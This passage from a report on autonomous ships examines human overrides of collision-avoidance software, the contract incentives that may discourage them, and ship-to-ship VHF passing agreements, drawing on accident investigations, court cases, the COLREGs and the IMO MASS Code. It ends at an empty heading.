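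Other demonstrations covered longer distances. In late 2021 Sea Machines sent an 11-metre craft on an autonomous voyage of 1,000 nautical miles, and in early 2022 Japan's MEGURI2040 programme demonstrated autonomous navigation on a container ship. Distance is a poor substitute for a count of overrides, because a thousand miles may include a dozen encounters or several hundred, and a ship that completes a crossing automatically may have met no other ships. The share of a voyage under automatic control is also a poor substitute. If a supervisor takes over for three minutes of a ten-hour voyage, the software is in control 99.5% of the time, but those three minutes may include the only difficult encounter.

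When a ship has no one on the bridge to answer the VHF, calls have to reach an operator ashore, who may be watching several ships. Krogness describes how a crew ashore would monitor several ships in SEAMLESS, a research project on autonomous shipping. In normal operation, the crew would see only the most critical information about each ship. If one ship had a problem, the system would alert the crew and switch the screens to a full view of that ship. If several ships had problems at once, another crew would take over some of them.

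That arrangement makes sense for steering, but it complicates the use of radio. An operator who answers a call about a ship that has raised no alert has only the reduced view at first, and must work out what the caller means before agreeing to anything. If another crew then takes over the ship, they need to be told about the agreement. Otherwise they would see a ship holding its course for no obvious reason and might well override it.

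### Penalties for taking over

The contract for the ferry route between Lavik and Oppedal, on Norway's west coast, tests what happens when interventions cost money. The route carried traffic equivalent to 1.2 million cars in 2022. The operator, Fjord1, must automate 23 functions on four ferries from 2027 and set up an onshore control centre, according to Ferry Shipping News' *Fjord1 and the Norwegian Public Roads Administration have signed a contract* (2024).

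Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?* (2026) describes ferries that must log every manual override and whose operator faces penalties of up to 240 million Norwegian kroner if it misses the automation targets. From 2027, the ferries must complete at least 10% of departures, and operate for five consecutive days, without human intervention. By 2034, the requirement rises to 80% of departures and 20 consecutive days.

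The second half of each target may be much harder to meet than the first. Suppose the ferries make 40 crossings a day, or 800 in a 20-day run, and a single override ends the run. To have an even chance of completing a given run, the crews could override only about once in 1,150 crossings, whereas the 80% target would allow one in five. An override late in a run would also waste more time, nearly three weeks if it happened on the nineteenth day.

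If traffic departed from rules or practice as often as it did in Husøysund, there would be about 70 departures in 800 crossings with other vessels present. The rate may well be lower between Lavik and Oppedal, where the new ferries will be 120 metres long, but the ferries would still have to handle each incident without anyone touching the controls.

Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Ole Andreas Alsos, who heads a laboratory for remote operation at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, think that the penalties could make crews hesitate. They expect crews to act when the danger is clear, but worry about uncertain cases, in which an operator only senses that something is wrong. Aalberg, whose survey of captains and mates found a widespread wish for human control, told Ocean Autonomy Cluster, "Crew should be encouraged to intervene when necessary."

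Crewed ferries provide evidence that this kind of pressure affects navigators. Some of the navigators Dreyer interviewed said that slowing down could involve paperwork and repercussions, and that they sometimes felt pressed to go faster than they considered safe. All of their examples involved passenger vessels. According to one account, fast ferry crews reduced speed no more than a couple of times a year. These navigators felt pressure even though they had full authority to slow down, just as a supervisor has full authority to take over.

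The incentives have a reasonable purpose, since a public body that pays for automation wants the operator to use it. Some overrides are also harmful, as two in the Storfjord experiment were, so a rule that discouraged only needless overrides would improve safety. But a log entry does not show whether an override was needless. A fairer contract could have independent experts review each override and exclude reasonable ones from the targets, including those that looked prudent at the time but proved unnecessary.

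Penalties could also change how supervisors use the radio. If taking over counts against the operator and a VHF call does not, a supervisor who dislikes the ferry's plan has a reason to ask the other ship to keep clear. The ferry would then complete the crossing without an override because the other ship had moved out of its way. Nobody has yet reported this, but a log of both calls and overrides would show it.

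Skills are another concern. Norwegian SciTech News reports that Aalberg was surprised by how many seafarers worried about becoming mentally lazy and too dependent on the technology. Aalberg compares them to drivers who suddenly have to manage with a paper map and a manual gearbox. A target of 80% leaves up to one departure in five for practice, but a run of 20 days would leave none. A crew could therefore be less prepared to take over after its most successful period than before it.

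It is too early to tell from this route which of these effects will occur. Shippax's *Fjord1 to begin operations on busy E39 corridor* reports that Fjord1 was due to take over on 1 September 2026 without its four new ferries, because the Turkish shipyard building them was late. When Fjord1 ordered the ferries, Workboat365 reported that automatic crossing and docking would come in 2027 and autonomous navigation in 2028. Early overrides may therefore have more to do with docking than with other ships. Because there are 23 automated functions, the total number of overrides would be useful only if the operator also published the reason for each one.

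### Reading a low override count

If an operator did report very few overrides, the system might be good, the waters might be easy, or the supervisor might be reluctant to intervene. An example with invented numbers shows how similar these cases can look. Three ferries each make 1,000 crossings, and their supervisors are equally good at telling faulty plans from sound ones. As in the earlier model, each supervisor overrides a plan once it looks suspicious enough.

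| Ferry | Encounters | Faulty plans | Overrides | Faulty plans let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, trusting supervisor | 200 | 2 | 21 | 1 |
| Easy waters, cautious supervisor | 60 | 6 | 20 | 2 |
| Poor system, reluctant supervisor | 200 | 20 | 21 | 13 |

Each ferry completes about 98% of its crossings without an override and would meet an 80% target. The third ferry lets through 13 faulty plans, more than the other two combined.

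The model makes the first supervisor in the table less suspicious than the second because a better planner alone does not reduce overrides very much. Most overrides in this model are of sound plans. If the cautious supervisor worked on the third ferry, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.7, the result would be 68 overrides. Replacing the poor system with the good one would cut faulty plans from 20 to 2, but overrides only to 61. The count falls to 21 when the supervisor learns to leave the system alone, whether or not the system deserves that trust.

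An operator could distinguish the three ferries by publishing the number of encounters alongside the overrides, and by having experts replay a sample of encounters in which nobody intervened. The replays matter more, because an override log does not record the faulty plans that a supervisor who is reluctant to intervene lets through. The experts could also compare each plan with what the other ship did.

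### Leaving the bridge empty

Plans announced in 2026 would go further and leave the bridge of a large ship unattended for part of a voyage. In June the Korean company Avikus began a study with its parent HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, the shipowner Polaris Shipping and ABS, an organisation that certifies ships. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* (2026) describes the test case, an ore carrier that can load about 325,000 tonnes and spends much of its time in open ocean. The bridge would be empty only where traffic is light, and the crew would stay on board.

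Polaris will use records from the ship to decide when the bridge must be staffed and when it can be empty, taking into account how fast the crew can respond. ABS will assess the concept's safety and compare it with the MASS Code. Avikus already has many ships to learn from, since HD Hyundai installs Avikus's navigation support system as standard on new ships. If Polaris includes past overrides in its analysis, the study could supply some of the figures missing elsewhere.

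The survey of captains by Wróbel and colleagues allows a rough estimate of that boundary. In the earlier head-on example, own ship had to be on its new course 4 miles from the other ship to pass it at 2 miles. If the ore carrier were in that position, the alarm would have to sound at 8.5 miles to allow three minutes for an officer to reach the bridge, three for a VHF call and three for the heavy ship to turn (the last two are assumptions). For the slowest captain in the survey, who needed ten minutes to reach the bridge, it would have to sound at 12 miles. An empty bridge therefore saves work only where other ships seldom come that close.

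The estimate covers calls that the ore carrier makes. Another ship's officer could call first, perhaps to settle the encounter early, while the bridge is still empty and the situation does not yet require the system to wake anyone. Unless the system recognises the call and either alerts the crew or passes it to someone who can answer, the officer will get no reply and may assume that the ore carrier is not keeping watch.

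## Accident investigations and court cases about passing agreements by radio

British guidance discourages officers from discussing manoeuvres with an approaching ship over VHF radio, even when someone is on the other bridge to answer. In *MGN 324 (M+F) Amendment 2* (2022), the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, which sets safety standards for British ships, calls the practice "fraught with danger and still discouraged". The agency cites a significant number of collisions in which one or both ships had used the radio to try to avoid colliding.

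### The cases in the British guidance

The agency describes four cases. In the oldest, from 1995, a judge thought that VHF conversation had very probably contributed to a collision, if only by distracting the officers from their radar. The judge advised shipping companies to forbid their officers from using VHF to agree on how to pass. The agency had already quoted this remark in a 2001 guidance note, *Dangers in the Use of VHF Radio in Collision Avoidance*.

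In a case published in 2002, two ships were approaching each other in fog. One called to propose passing "red to red", which means port to port, because ships carry a red light on the port side. The other acknowledged the call, but the caller spoke poor English and had meant "green to green", or starboard to starboard. Neither ship monitored the manoeuvre effectively, and they collided.

In a case published in 2006, an officer agreed to pass an approaching ship starboard to starboard, but the person who accepted was on a different ship. The agreement required a turn contrary to the COLREGs. By the time both ships realised that they had turned towards each other, it was too late. The agency adds that the ships would have passed clear, despite the mistaken identity, if the officer had agreed to a manoeuvre that followed the rules. Agreeing to follow the rules is fairly safe even with the wrong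 ship, because the right ship will probably follow them too, but agreeing to break a rule is safe only if the right person has heard and understood the agreement.

The most recent case involves a bulk carrier and a container ship whose officers negotiated a manoeuvre contrary to the rules. The agency does not name the ships, but the details match a collision in the East China Sea that Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) investigated. The two accounts differ in some respects. According to the agency, there was very little traffic, both ships used English as their working language, and a relieving officer could not follow the conversation. MAIB's *Collision between CMA CGM Florida and Chou Shan* (2014) describes a group of fishing vessels and two other merchant ships nearby, gives Mandarin as the bulk carrier's working language, and identifies the officer who could not follow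 the conversation as the one in charge of the watch. Officers are most likely to want to talk in crowded, awkward encounters like the one MAIB describes.

### CMA CGM Florida and Chou Shan

Just after midnight on 19 March 2013, the 294-metre container ship *CMA CGM Florida* was heading roughly north-east at about 23 knots. *Chou Shan*, a 289-metre bulk carrier, was heading south at about 11.5 knots and had the container ship on its starboard side, so *Chou Shan* would have to give way if a risk of collision arose. Visibility was at least 4 miles.

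Two second officers were on the container ship's bridge. The one in charge of the watch was Filipino and did not understand Mandarin. The other was Chinese, had joined the ship the day before and was there to learn the equipment. They spoke English to each other.

| Time | What happened | Distance apart (miles) | Predicted CPA (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:02 | *Florida* begins a series of small turns to starboard to avoid fishing vessels | 14 | More than 1.5 |
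| 00:19 | *Chou Shan*'s officer calls in Mandarin and asks *Florida* to pass astern; the Chinese officer says it will turn back after avoiding a fishing boat | About 5 (estimate) | Less than 0.5 |
| 00:21 | *Florida* turns 5° to port | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| 00:26 | *Florida* turns another 5° to port; *Chou Shan* turns 10° to port | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Just after 00:27 | After a third 5° turn to port, the Chinese officer calls and asks to pass port to port; *Chou Shan*'s officer objects, then agrees and starts turning to starboard | Just under 2 | 0.3 |
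| 00:30 | *Florida* turns 10° to starboard | | |
| 00:31 | *Chou Shan* turns hard to starboard; *Florida*'s watch officer orders hard to port, then hard to starboard | | |
| 00:33 | *Chou Shan*'s bow hits *Florida*'s port side | 0 | |

An earlier call had prompted the one at 00:19. *Florida*'s watch officer had asked his Chinese colleague to tell a fishing vessel to keep clear. The fishing vessel did not answer, but *Chou Shan*'s officer heard the call and realised that somebody on *Florida* spoke Mandarin. MAIB concludes that asking *Florida* to pass astern was a convenient way for *Chou Shan*'s officer to avoid giving way.

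The two officers on *Florida* did not have the same understanding of the agreement with *Chou Shan*. The Chinese officer told his colleague that *Chou Shan* wanted them to pass its stern and, in broken English, that they would change course after the fishing boat. The watch officer did not realise that this was an agreement. He thought the request was inappropriate because *Chou Shan* was the give-way vessel, and he turned to port mainly to leave room for a third merchant ship. *Chou Shan*'s officer took these turns as the start of the agreed manoeuvre. Because the agreement did not specify when *Florida* would turn or how far, he had little reason to doubt this until about 00:26.

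In the second call, *Chou Shan*'s officer pointed out that a port-to-port passing would require a large turn. The Chinese officer replied that "our captain" wanted it, although the captain was not on the bridge and heard about the encounter only 18 seconds before the collision. The Chinese officer also promised that both ships would turn. But he told the watch officer on his own ship only that *Chou Shan* had agreed, so the watch officer expected *Chou Shan* to make the turn.

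The ships had several chances to avoid the collision. At 00:02, one large turn to starboard would have taken *Florida* clear of the whole bottleneck. At 00:21, *Chou Shan* could still have given way comfortably. An immediate 60-degree turn to starboard would have taken it past *Florida* at about 1.2 miles, by the CPA formulas, if *Florida* had held its course. At about 00:27, according to MAIB, *Florida*'s watch officer could have sounded five short blasts and turned to starboard. By 00:30, only a large turn by *Florida* could have made the second agreement work. The officer turned 10 degrees and ordered the large turn about a minute later.

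When the second call began, the radar CPA was 0.3 miles. That is far too close for ships of this size, but they might have missed each other if both had kept going straight. This is uncertain because radar predictions of CPA can be wrong by about 0.3 miles, as experts agreed in a later court case, *FMG Hong Kong Shipping Limited v The Owners of the MSC Apollo* (Teare, 2023).

Nobody was hurt, but *Florida* lost about 610 tonnes of fuel oil. MAIB called the use of VHF unnecessary and a significant contributing factor. It also criticised the watch officer's small turns and heavy reliance on a list of AIS targets. But the safety manual for *Chou Shan* told officers to use VHF in busy waters "to avoid misunderstanding", and the standing orders on *Florida* could be read as allowing officers to call any ship they had identified.

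### An agreement undone by a third ship

In the case Malta investigated, the first radio agreement was reasonable and both sides understood it. The Marine Safety Investigation Unit's *Safety investigation into the collision between the Maltese registered LNG carrier ASEEM* (2020) describes an encounter off Fujairah, United Arab Emirates, on the night of 24 March 2019. *Aseem*, a 285-metre gas carrier, was about to enter a half-mile-wide channel between anchorages as *Shinyo Ocean*, a 330-metre oil tanker, was coming out. At about 23:41 *Aseem*'s master radioed that his ship would circle to starboard until the channel was clear. The tanker's officer replied that *Shinyo Ocean* would turn to port and head north. Both ships began these manoeuvres.

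Five minutes after the call, the tanker's master noticed a third ship, *Silva*, about to cross ahead. He asked it to turn to port and pass behind the tanker. *Silva* replied that the tanker should slow down. The tanker's officer also suggested slowing down, but the master turned hard to starboard, back towards the channel and *Aseem*.

At 23:56, *Shinyo Ocean*'s master called *Aseem* to explain the change, saying that he would continue swinging to starboard and that *Aseem* could head for the channel. The third officer on *Aseem* told his master that *Shinyo Ocean* had stopped. The investigators think the officer misheard "starboard" as "stopped". Three minutes later, *Aseem*'s master asked whether *Shinyo Ocean* had really stopped, and the officer found that it was making 6.5 knots.

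At 00:00 the two ships were predicted to pass 0.4 miles apart in five minutes. Their crews spent much of that time on the radio, each asking what the other intended and suggesting what it might do, while an anchored ship lay ahead of *Aseem*. The two ships collided at 00:06, 25 minutes after the first call.

The Marine Safety Investigation Unit named the continued conversation as the immediate cause. The tanker's speed, which the unit also lists as an immediate safety factor, deserves at least as much attention. *Shinyo Ocean* had reached about 10 knots where the limit was 5, and was crossing an anchorage it had no permission to enter. If the tanker had slowed when its officer suggested doing so, it might have let *Silva* pass and then kept to the original agreement.

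The unit still thought that talking by radio can help to prevent a close-quarters situation if the ships have identified each other and have little room to manoeuvre, but that they need to act once they are close.

### What the courts have decided

English judges make a similar distinction, but they give more weight to whether an agreement follows the COLREGs. The leading case concerns two bulk carriers that collided in the East China Sea in June 1995. Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *Owners of “The Mineral Dampier” v The Owners of “The Hanjin Madras”* reports that *Mineral Dampier* sank with the loss of all 27 crew. According to a summary of *Mineral Dampier v Hanjin Madras*, the ships had agreed on a course that would breach the rules, and one of them then did not do what it had agreed. In 2001 the Court of Appeal upheld an 80/20 division of the blame. The judges observed that VHF can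 help when a give-way vessel tells the other ship about a manoeuvre that follows the rules, but that only quite exceptional circumstances would justify agreeing on one that conflicts with them.

Sir Nigel Teare applied that test in the *MSC Apollo* case. In August 2020, the 300-metre container ship *MSC Apollo* was approaching the Chinese port of Tianjin as several ships were leaving, including the 327-metre ore carrier *FMG Sydney*. *Apollo* had to give way and should have turned to starboard. Instead, its master turned to port in small steps to cross ahead of the departing ships, and asked three of them to pass starboard to starboard.

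The ship to port of *Sydney* agreed. The ship to starboard of *Sydney* refused and insisted on passing port to port. *Apollo*'s master accepted and ordered a hard turn to starboard, but cancelled it within half a minute, apparently because he had just noticed the danger from *Sydney*, which lay between the other two. About two minutes before the collision he called *Sydney*, which also refused. The ships were still arguing by radio about a minute before they collided.

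Teare held *Apollo* solely to blame. He rejected the argument by *Apollo*'s lawyers that *Sydney*'s master should have called to ask what *Apollo* was doing. Teare reasoned that by the time the master had any doubt, he needed to keep a careful look-out and had no time to talk. *Apollo*'s radio contact with yet another ship had already caused confusion about who was speaking to whom. Teare also found no fault in refusing an agreement that would have broken the crossing rule. Mondaq's *FMG Hong Kong Shipping Ltd v Owners of the MSC APOLLO* reports that the Court of Appeal later refused permission to challenge the findings of fault and gave permission to appeal only on whether the head-on rule applied.

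The lawyers also produced a reconstruction in which *Sydney* accepted *Apollo*'s request, turned to port and avoided the collision. Teare agreed that such a turn might have worked but still considered it wrong, because the rules discourage it and the master could not have known the result. That is a sensible way to judge a master, but for safety research, the reconstruction illustrates that breaking the rules by agreement can sometimes prevent a collision, even if it is a bad general policy.

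*Sydney*'s master also overheard *Apollo* agree to pass the other ship port to port, which suggested that *Apollo* was about to turn to starboard. Teare treated such listening as part of a good look-out. But *Apollo* soon abandoned the turn, so the information was out of date almost at once.

### How radio agreements fail

These cases involve five kinds of failure. Most could also happen to a supervisor in a remote operation centre.

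| Failure | Example | With a supervisor ashore |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong ship | The agreement in the 2006 case | Remains; the supervisor could also confuse two of the ships in his or her care |
| Wrong meaning | "Red to red" for "green to green"; "starboard" heard as "stopped" | Remains; the software also needs to know what the supervisor agreed |
| Lost time | *Aseem* and *Shinyo Ocean* | Remains if the ship delays its manoeuvre until the call ends |
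| A plan contrary to the rules | *Chou Shan*'s request that *Florida* pass astern | Remains, but software could warn the supervisor before he or she accepts |
| Nobody checks that the other ship follows the plan | The ships in fog in the 2002 case | Software could do much of the checking |

AIS makes it easier to call the right ship because the display shows a name, but it does not remove the risk of mistaken identity. Steamship Mutual's *Dangers in the use of VHF for the purpose of Collision Avoidance*, an article by a marine insurer, warns that AIS labels can jump between ships that are close together. Transport Malta's *The Use of VHF Radio Communication and AIS for Collision Avoidance*, a notice issued after the *Aseem* investigation, explains that some weather conditions carry VHF signals much further than usual, so a ship many miles away in a similar encounter may answer the call.

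The collision of *CMA CGM Florida* shows how misunderstandings could arise on an autonomous ship. One officer talked while another, who did not understand the conversation, decided where the ship would go. On an autonomous ship, the supervisor would do the talking and the planner would choose the course. If the supervisor agreed to pass astern but did not enter this in the system, the planner would lack that information, as *Florida*'s watch officer did. The other ship could then mistake the planner's next turn, made for some other reason, for the agreed manoeuvre. Porathe's proposed screen, on which the operator clicks on the route another ship has reported, would partly solve this problem. Without such a function, the supervisor would have to take over the steering to keep the agreement.

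The officers on *Aseem* had to talk, steer and keep a look-out at the same time. A supervised autonomous ship may lose less time to a radio call, because its software can start the planned turn while the supervisor talks, unless the supervisor is proposing a different turn.

Passing agreements that break the COLREGs are the most dangerous, because they make other mistakes harder to recover from. In December 2012 the crews of the *Baltic Ace* and *Corvus J* agreed by radio on a manoeuvre contrary to the COLREGs. Steamship Mutual reports that the ships collided eight minutes after the first call and that 11 people died. Such agreements can also endanger other ships, whose crews will expect both vessels to follow the rules and may not have heard the call or understood the language.

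Checking that another ship is keeping to an agreement should be easier for software than for a busy officer. *Misuse of VHF radio communications and the COLREGS*, from the British confidential reporting programme CHIRP, advises officers to assume that the other ship has not taken the agreed action until they see it happening. A program can compare the other ship's course with the agreement every few seconds and raise an alarm if they differ, but the agreement has to be definite. The promise made on *Florida*, "I will turn back after I have avoided it", contains no course and no time. A supervisor who wants the software to check an agreement has to ask for both.

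### Calls that did not end in a collision

All these accounts are of collisions. Investigators do not examine radio calls between ships that go on to pass safely, so accident reports can show how a call contributed to a collision, but not whether calling makes encounters more dangerous on average.

To find similar cases, MAIB asked investigators in other countries for accidents with at least one of four features, including the use of VHF to negotiate avoiding action. The investigators identified eight, five of which involved VHF negotiation. Because MAIB had asked for such accidents, these figures do not show how common they are.

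Even a complete list of collisions would leave out the most important number, which is how often ships talk and then pass safely. Let *s* be the share of collisions that follow a radio negotiation, and *c* the share of all comparable encounters in which the ships negotiate. The risk of collision with negotiation, relative to the risk without it, is

relative risk = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] / [*c* / (1 − *c*)]

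Suppose that half of all collisions follow a negotiation. The table gives the relative risk for three invented values of *c*.

| Encounters in which ships negotiate | Relative risk of collision with negotiation |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.25 |

The same accident reports could therefore fit a practice that multiplies the risk by nine or one that cuts it by three-quarters. A watchkeeper complained to CHIRP that agreements by VHF had increased hugely over ten years, sometimes amounting to "continuous chatter". If that is typical of busy waters, most of these agreements must end without a collision. Knowing *c* would still not show whether calls raise the risk, because officers probably call more often when an encounter already looks dangerous. Calls would then be associated with collisions even if they did no harm.

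A call shortly before a collision may also have had no effect on it. The Singapore High Court (2017) considered a VHF exchange minutes before a collision, and treated whether the exchange had caused the collision as a separate question. The transcript from *CMA CGM Florida* is much stronger evidence than a record showing only that a call took place, because it shows how each misunderstanding led to the next turn. It supports warnings about particular practices, such as agreeing to break a rule, better than it supports a ban on all calls.

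The official advice has never completely banned passing agreements by radio. In its 2001 note, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency accepted occasional use of VHF "especially in pilotage waters", where local pilots guide ships, provided that officers complied with the rules. In the 2022 version, the agency gives pilotage waters as an example and asks officers to comply with the rules as far as possible. The exception makes sense because a ship in a narrow channel may not have room for the large turn that would make its intentions obvious, and pilots are more likely than officers on passing ships to share a language and know each other's habits.

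Sometimes radio is the only practical way to tell another ship what it needs to know. Mr Justice Baker decided a case about two bulk carriers, *Belpareil* and *Kiran Australia*, that collided off Bangladesh in November 2021. *Belpareil* had been dragging its anchor. The law firm Hill Dickinson's *Admiralty Court apportions liability for collision* describes how its crew used VHF to warn other ships, seek a tug and coordinate with *Kiran Australia* when the two were 30 to 50 metres apart. The ships still collided, but it is hard to see how silence would have helped. The supervisor of an autonomous ship that had lost its engine or steering would also need to explain the problem to other ships.

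Ships can also collide after saying too little. In *KIVELI & AFINA I*, Lord Justice Foxton (2026) describes a collision between two bulk carriers at night off southern Greece in March 2021. Seven minutes before the collision, *Afina I* flashed a signal lamp at *Kiveli*, but nobody on *Kiveli* was keeping a proper look-out. Five minutes later, *Kiveli* began a hard turn to port, without which the ships would not have collided. Foxton's account mentions no radio call. A call might have drawn the attention of *Kiveli*'s officer in time, or it might have started an argument like the one between *Apollo* and *Sydney*. *Afina I* could have limited that risk by announcing only the turn to starboard that the head-on rule required, then making it whether or not *Kiveli* replied.

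## What the collision rules and the MASS Code say about overriding and agreeing

The head-on rule required *Afina I* to turn to starboard, so it could have done so without the other ship's agreement. A supervisor who overrides such a turn with a different manoeuvre needs a legal justification, and consent over the radio is rarely enough. The COLREGs apply equally whether software, an officer on the bridge or an operator ashore chose the manoeuvre.

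### When a ship may depart from the rules

Rule 2(a) makes a ship, its owner, its master and its crew answerable for neglecting the rules or any precaution required by the ordinary practice of seamen or the special circumstances of the case. Good seamanship therefore adds to the other rules and does not replace them. Long experience does not excuse an override that breaks Rule 14. A supervisor who watches a plan go wrong and does nothing is also answerable, even if the plan complied with every other rule.

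Rule 2(b) allows a ship to depart from the rules when special circumstances, including the limitations of the ships involved, make this "necessary to avoid immediate danger". Convenience does not meet that test. In the earlier example, two ships approach head-on at 15 knots each, 6 miles apart in open water. The danger is 12 minutes away and a turn to starboard would avoid it, so Rule 2(b) does not allow a turn to port, even if that would suit own ship's route better and the other officer agrees.

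A rock or a third ship to starboard might make the turn to port necessary, but not if slowing down would be enough.

Breaking an agreement can be dangerous even if the ships should not have made it. If both ships have begun turning to port to pass starboard to starboard, and one supervisor suddenly remembers Rule 14 and turns to starboard, that turn could cause a collision. The supervisor may then be at fault both for making the agreement and for abandoning it carelessly.

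Two officers who agree to stay well clear of each other while their ships are still 15 miles apart may not be departing from any rule, because the duties to give way and to stand on begin only when there is a risk of collision.

### How Rule 17 limits the moment of an override

When own ship is the stand-on vessel, the same override can be a breach at one moment and a duty a few minutes later.

| Situation | Stand-on vessel's duty | What this means for the supervisor |
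|---|---|---|
| No risk of collision yet | None under Rule 17 | May change course |
| Risk of collision, and the other ship still has time to give way | Hold course and speed | Should leave a plan to hold course alone |
| The other ship is apparently not taking proper action | May manoeuvre | May override, but in a crossing should avoid turning to port for a ship on the port side |
| The other ship can no longer avoid a collision alone | Must take the action that will best help | Must override if the system is still holding course |

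The last stage can be very short. If the target vessel in the crossing example from the start of the report approached from port instead, it would have to give way. Both ships make 12 knots, and we assume the target vessel needs two minutes to turn 90 degrees. To clear own ship by half a mile, it must start turning about four and a half minutes before the ships would collide, when they are 1.3 miles apart. To clear it by a tenth of a mile, it can wait until two and a half minutes before, when they are 0.7 miles apart.

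The duty to act probably begins nearer the later of these times, because it depends on whether the give-way vessel can still avoid a collision. The captains whom Wróbel and colleagues surveyed needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand an emergency. A supervisor who has to come from a cabin must therefore get the alert while intervention is still optional.

A radio call does not suspend any of these duties. If the give-way vessel's officer promises to turn, the supervisor might keep waiting even after it is apparent that the vessel will not turn. A give-way vessel also cannot transfer its duty by asking the other ship to keep clear, because Rule 17 expressly leaves that duty in place. The ferry supervisor might make such a request to avoid logging an override, but if the ferry had to give way, it would still be answerable for failing to do so.

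### Whether a proper look-out includes asking

Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a look-out by sight, hearing and all available means, so that it can fully appraise the situation and the risk of collision.

Supervisors who want to call the other ship can find some support here, because VHF is an available means and an answer might reveal what the other ship intends. But the means must also be appropriate to the circumstances, and Teare rejected this argument for the master of *FMG Sydney*, who had no time left to talk. Listening to other ships' calls is easier to justify because it takes less attention and does not commit the ship to anything.

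Rule 5 does not state that a person must keep the look-out. Supporters of autonomous ships can argue that cameras and microphones provide sight and hearing, and that software can appraise what they pick up. Sceptics can reply that a full appraisal takes human judgement. If an operator gives each of six ships ten minutes an hour, each ship is in breach of Rule 5 for the other fifty minutes unless the software counts as a look-out.

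### Agreement by whistle

The COLREGs contain one procedure for agreeing on a manoeuvre, and it uses the whistle. It applies when a ship wants to overtake another in a narrow channel and the ship ahead has to make room. Under Rules 9 and 34:

- The overtaking ship sounds two prolonged blasts followed by one short blast if it intends to pass on the other's starboard side, or by two short blasts for the port side.
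- If the ship ahead agrees, it sounds one prolonged, one short, one prolonged and one short blast, and makes room.
- If the ship ahead is in doubt, it may sound at least five short and rapid blasts.

Without the answering signal there is no agreement. Even with it, the overtaking ship must still keep clear under Rule 13.

This procedure avoids several of the faults that led to collisions after radio calls. It needs no common language and allows only two proposals. The COLREGs give the whistle of a ship 200 metres or longer a typical range of 2 miles, so a distant ship is unlikely to answer by mistake. But nothing in the signal identifies the ship it is meant for, and a ship close by could still misunderstand it. An autonomous ship needs microphones to detect the signal and a person or program able to answer. If it does not answer, the ship behind has no agreement to overtake and may have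 to follow it for the length of the channel.

Under the COLREGs, sound signals in head-on and crossing encounters announce a turn and need no agreement or reply from the other ship. One short blast means "I am altering my course to starboard" and two mean the same for port.

### The American exception

The United States allows more scope for agreement on its inland waters, including rivers and harbours. The U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland* combines the COLREGs and the American Inland Rules and marks the differences. Under the Inland Rules, when ships under power meet or cross within half a mile of each other, they sound one short blast to propose passing port to port, or two to propose passing starboard to starboard. A ship that agrees repeats the signal, and one that doubts the proposal sounds the danger signal.

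Inland Rule 34(h) lets ships make this agreement by radiotelephone instead. If they agree on how to meet, cross or overtake, they may still sound the whistle signals but don't have to. If they fail to agree, the full wording in the U.S. Code (2003) requires them to exchange whistle signals in good time, and those signals prevail. The rule has since moved from statute to regulation, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) gives the same permission. Rule 34 remains in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Navigation Rules* (2024) as section 83.34.

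Rule 34(h) only lets an agreement replace the whistle signals. The permission to pass starboard to starboard comes from Inland Rule 14, which requires ships that meet head-on to pass port to port "unless otherwise agreed". The international Rule 14 lacks those words. Ships that agree to pass starboard to starboard can therefore be following the rules on the Mississippi but are probably breaking them in the English Channel. The Inland Rule for crossing encounters has no exception for agreements.

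American law also supports the practice in ways that the COLREGs do not. The Vessel Bridge-to-Bridge Radiotelephone Act requires many ships to keep a listening watch on a set frequency, and Coast Guard regulations require whoever keeps it to speak English. This reduces the risk of a failed call or a language problem, although the wrong ship can still answer. On a ship bound for an American port, a collision avoidance system has to switch rules where the COLREGs give way to the inland rules, because two short blasts announce a turn to port under the COLREGs but propose a way of passing under the inland rules.

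### What the MASS Code expects of people

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) makes recommendations, using "should" where a binding text would use "shall". It supplements the COLREGs and cannot change them. The Code covers cargo ships subject to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety. IMO also invites governments to apply it to autonomous ships of less than 500 gross tonnage. It does not cover passenger ferries such as those planned between Lavik and Oppedal.

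IMO defines "override" as taking over control of functions that are under autonomous or remote operation. This covers a master on board who takes control back from an operator ashore, but it would not cover rejecting a plan without taking control.

The master, who is always responsible for the ship, should have the means to intervene. The master may work ashore only when nobody is on board. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at a time, and each needs enough time to understand the situation before taking command. According to IMO's report, the meeting that adopted the Code decided that the Code did not need separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks for now. Companies will therefore have to decide in their own procedures whether an operator may agree with another ship on how to pass without asking the master.

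Under the MASS Code, remote operators should have training in remote operation and qualifications at least equal to those in the international convention on seafarers' training (STCW). They should always be able and prepared to take over "without risk to the outcome of the task". The simulator results suggest that this is demanding, since 16 of 28 watchkeepers never reacted to a drifting gyrocompass. The Code also calls for "ample time and sufficient information" but doesn't specify a length of time.

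IMO recommends that the override for taking control be simple to operate, independent of the systems it controls, and immediate. The bridge at Storfjord, where students could veto the plan and steer by hand, may have come close to meeting this recommendation. Only one location may have control at a time, and both the ship and the remote operation centre should show which location has it.

The navigation system should continuously monitor all the information it needs and predict how the situation will develop. Operators may keep a watch from ashore, and their duties should be designed to help them stay attentive. Action to avoid a collision should follow the COLREGs, be timely and not create another intolerable risk. An autonomous ship has no privileges over conventional ships, so it cannot expect others to keep clear just because it has no crew.

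Under the MASS Code, a remote operator should be able to monitor what the ship receives and transmits by radio, and to exchange timely and accurate information with others. The SOLAS rules on working language, which require English for safety calls between bridges unless the speakers share another language, also apply to the remote operations centre. An operator may talk to another ship, but the Code contains no procedure for agreeing how to pass, and the COLREGs determine what effect any agreement has.

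The ship's data should allow investigators to reconstruct its operation, including automated decisions, and the operator should keep the data for at least 30 days. After a collision, investigators could then compare the plan that the supervisor rejected with the manoeuvre that replaced it. They could do the same for overrides that ended safely, if someone requested the data before the operator deleted it.

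### What the Code leaves to governments

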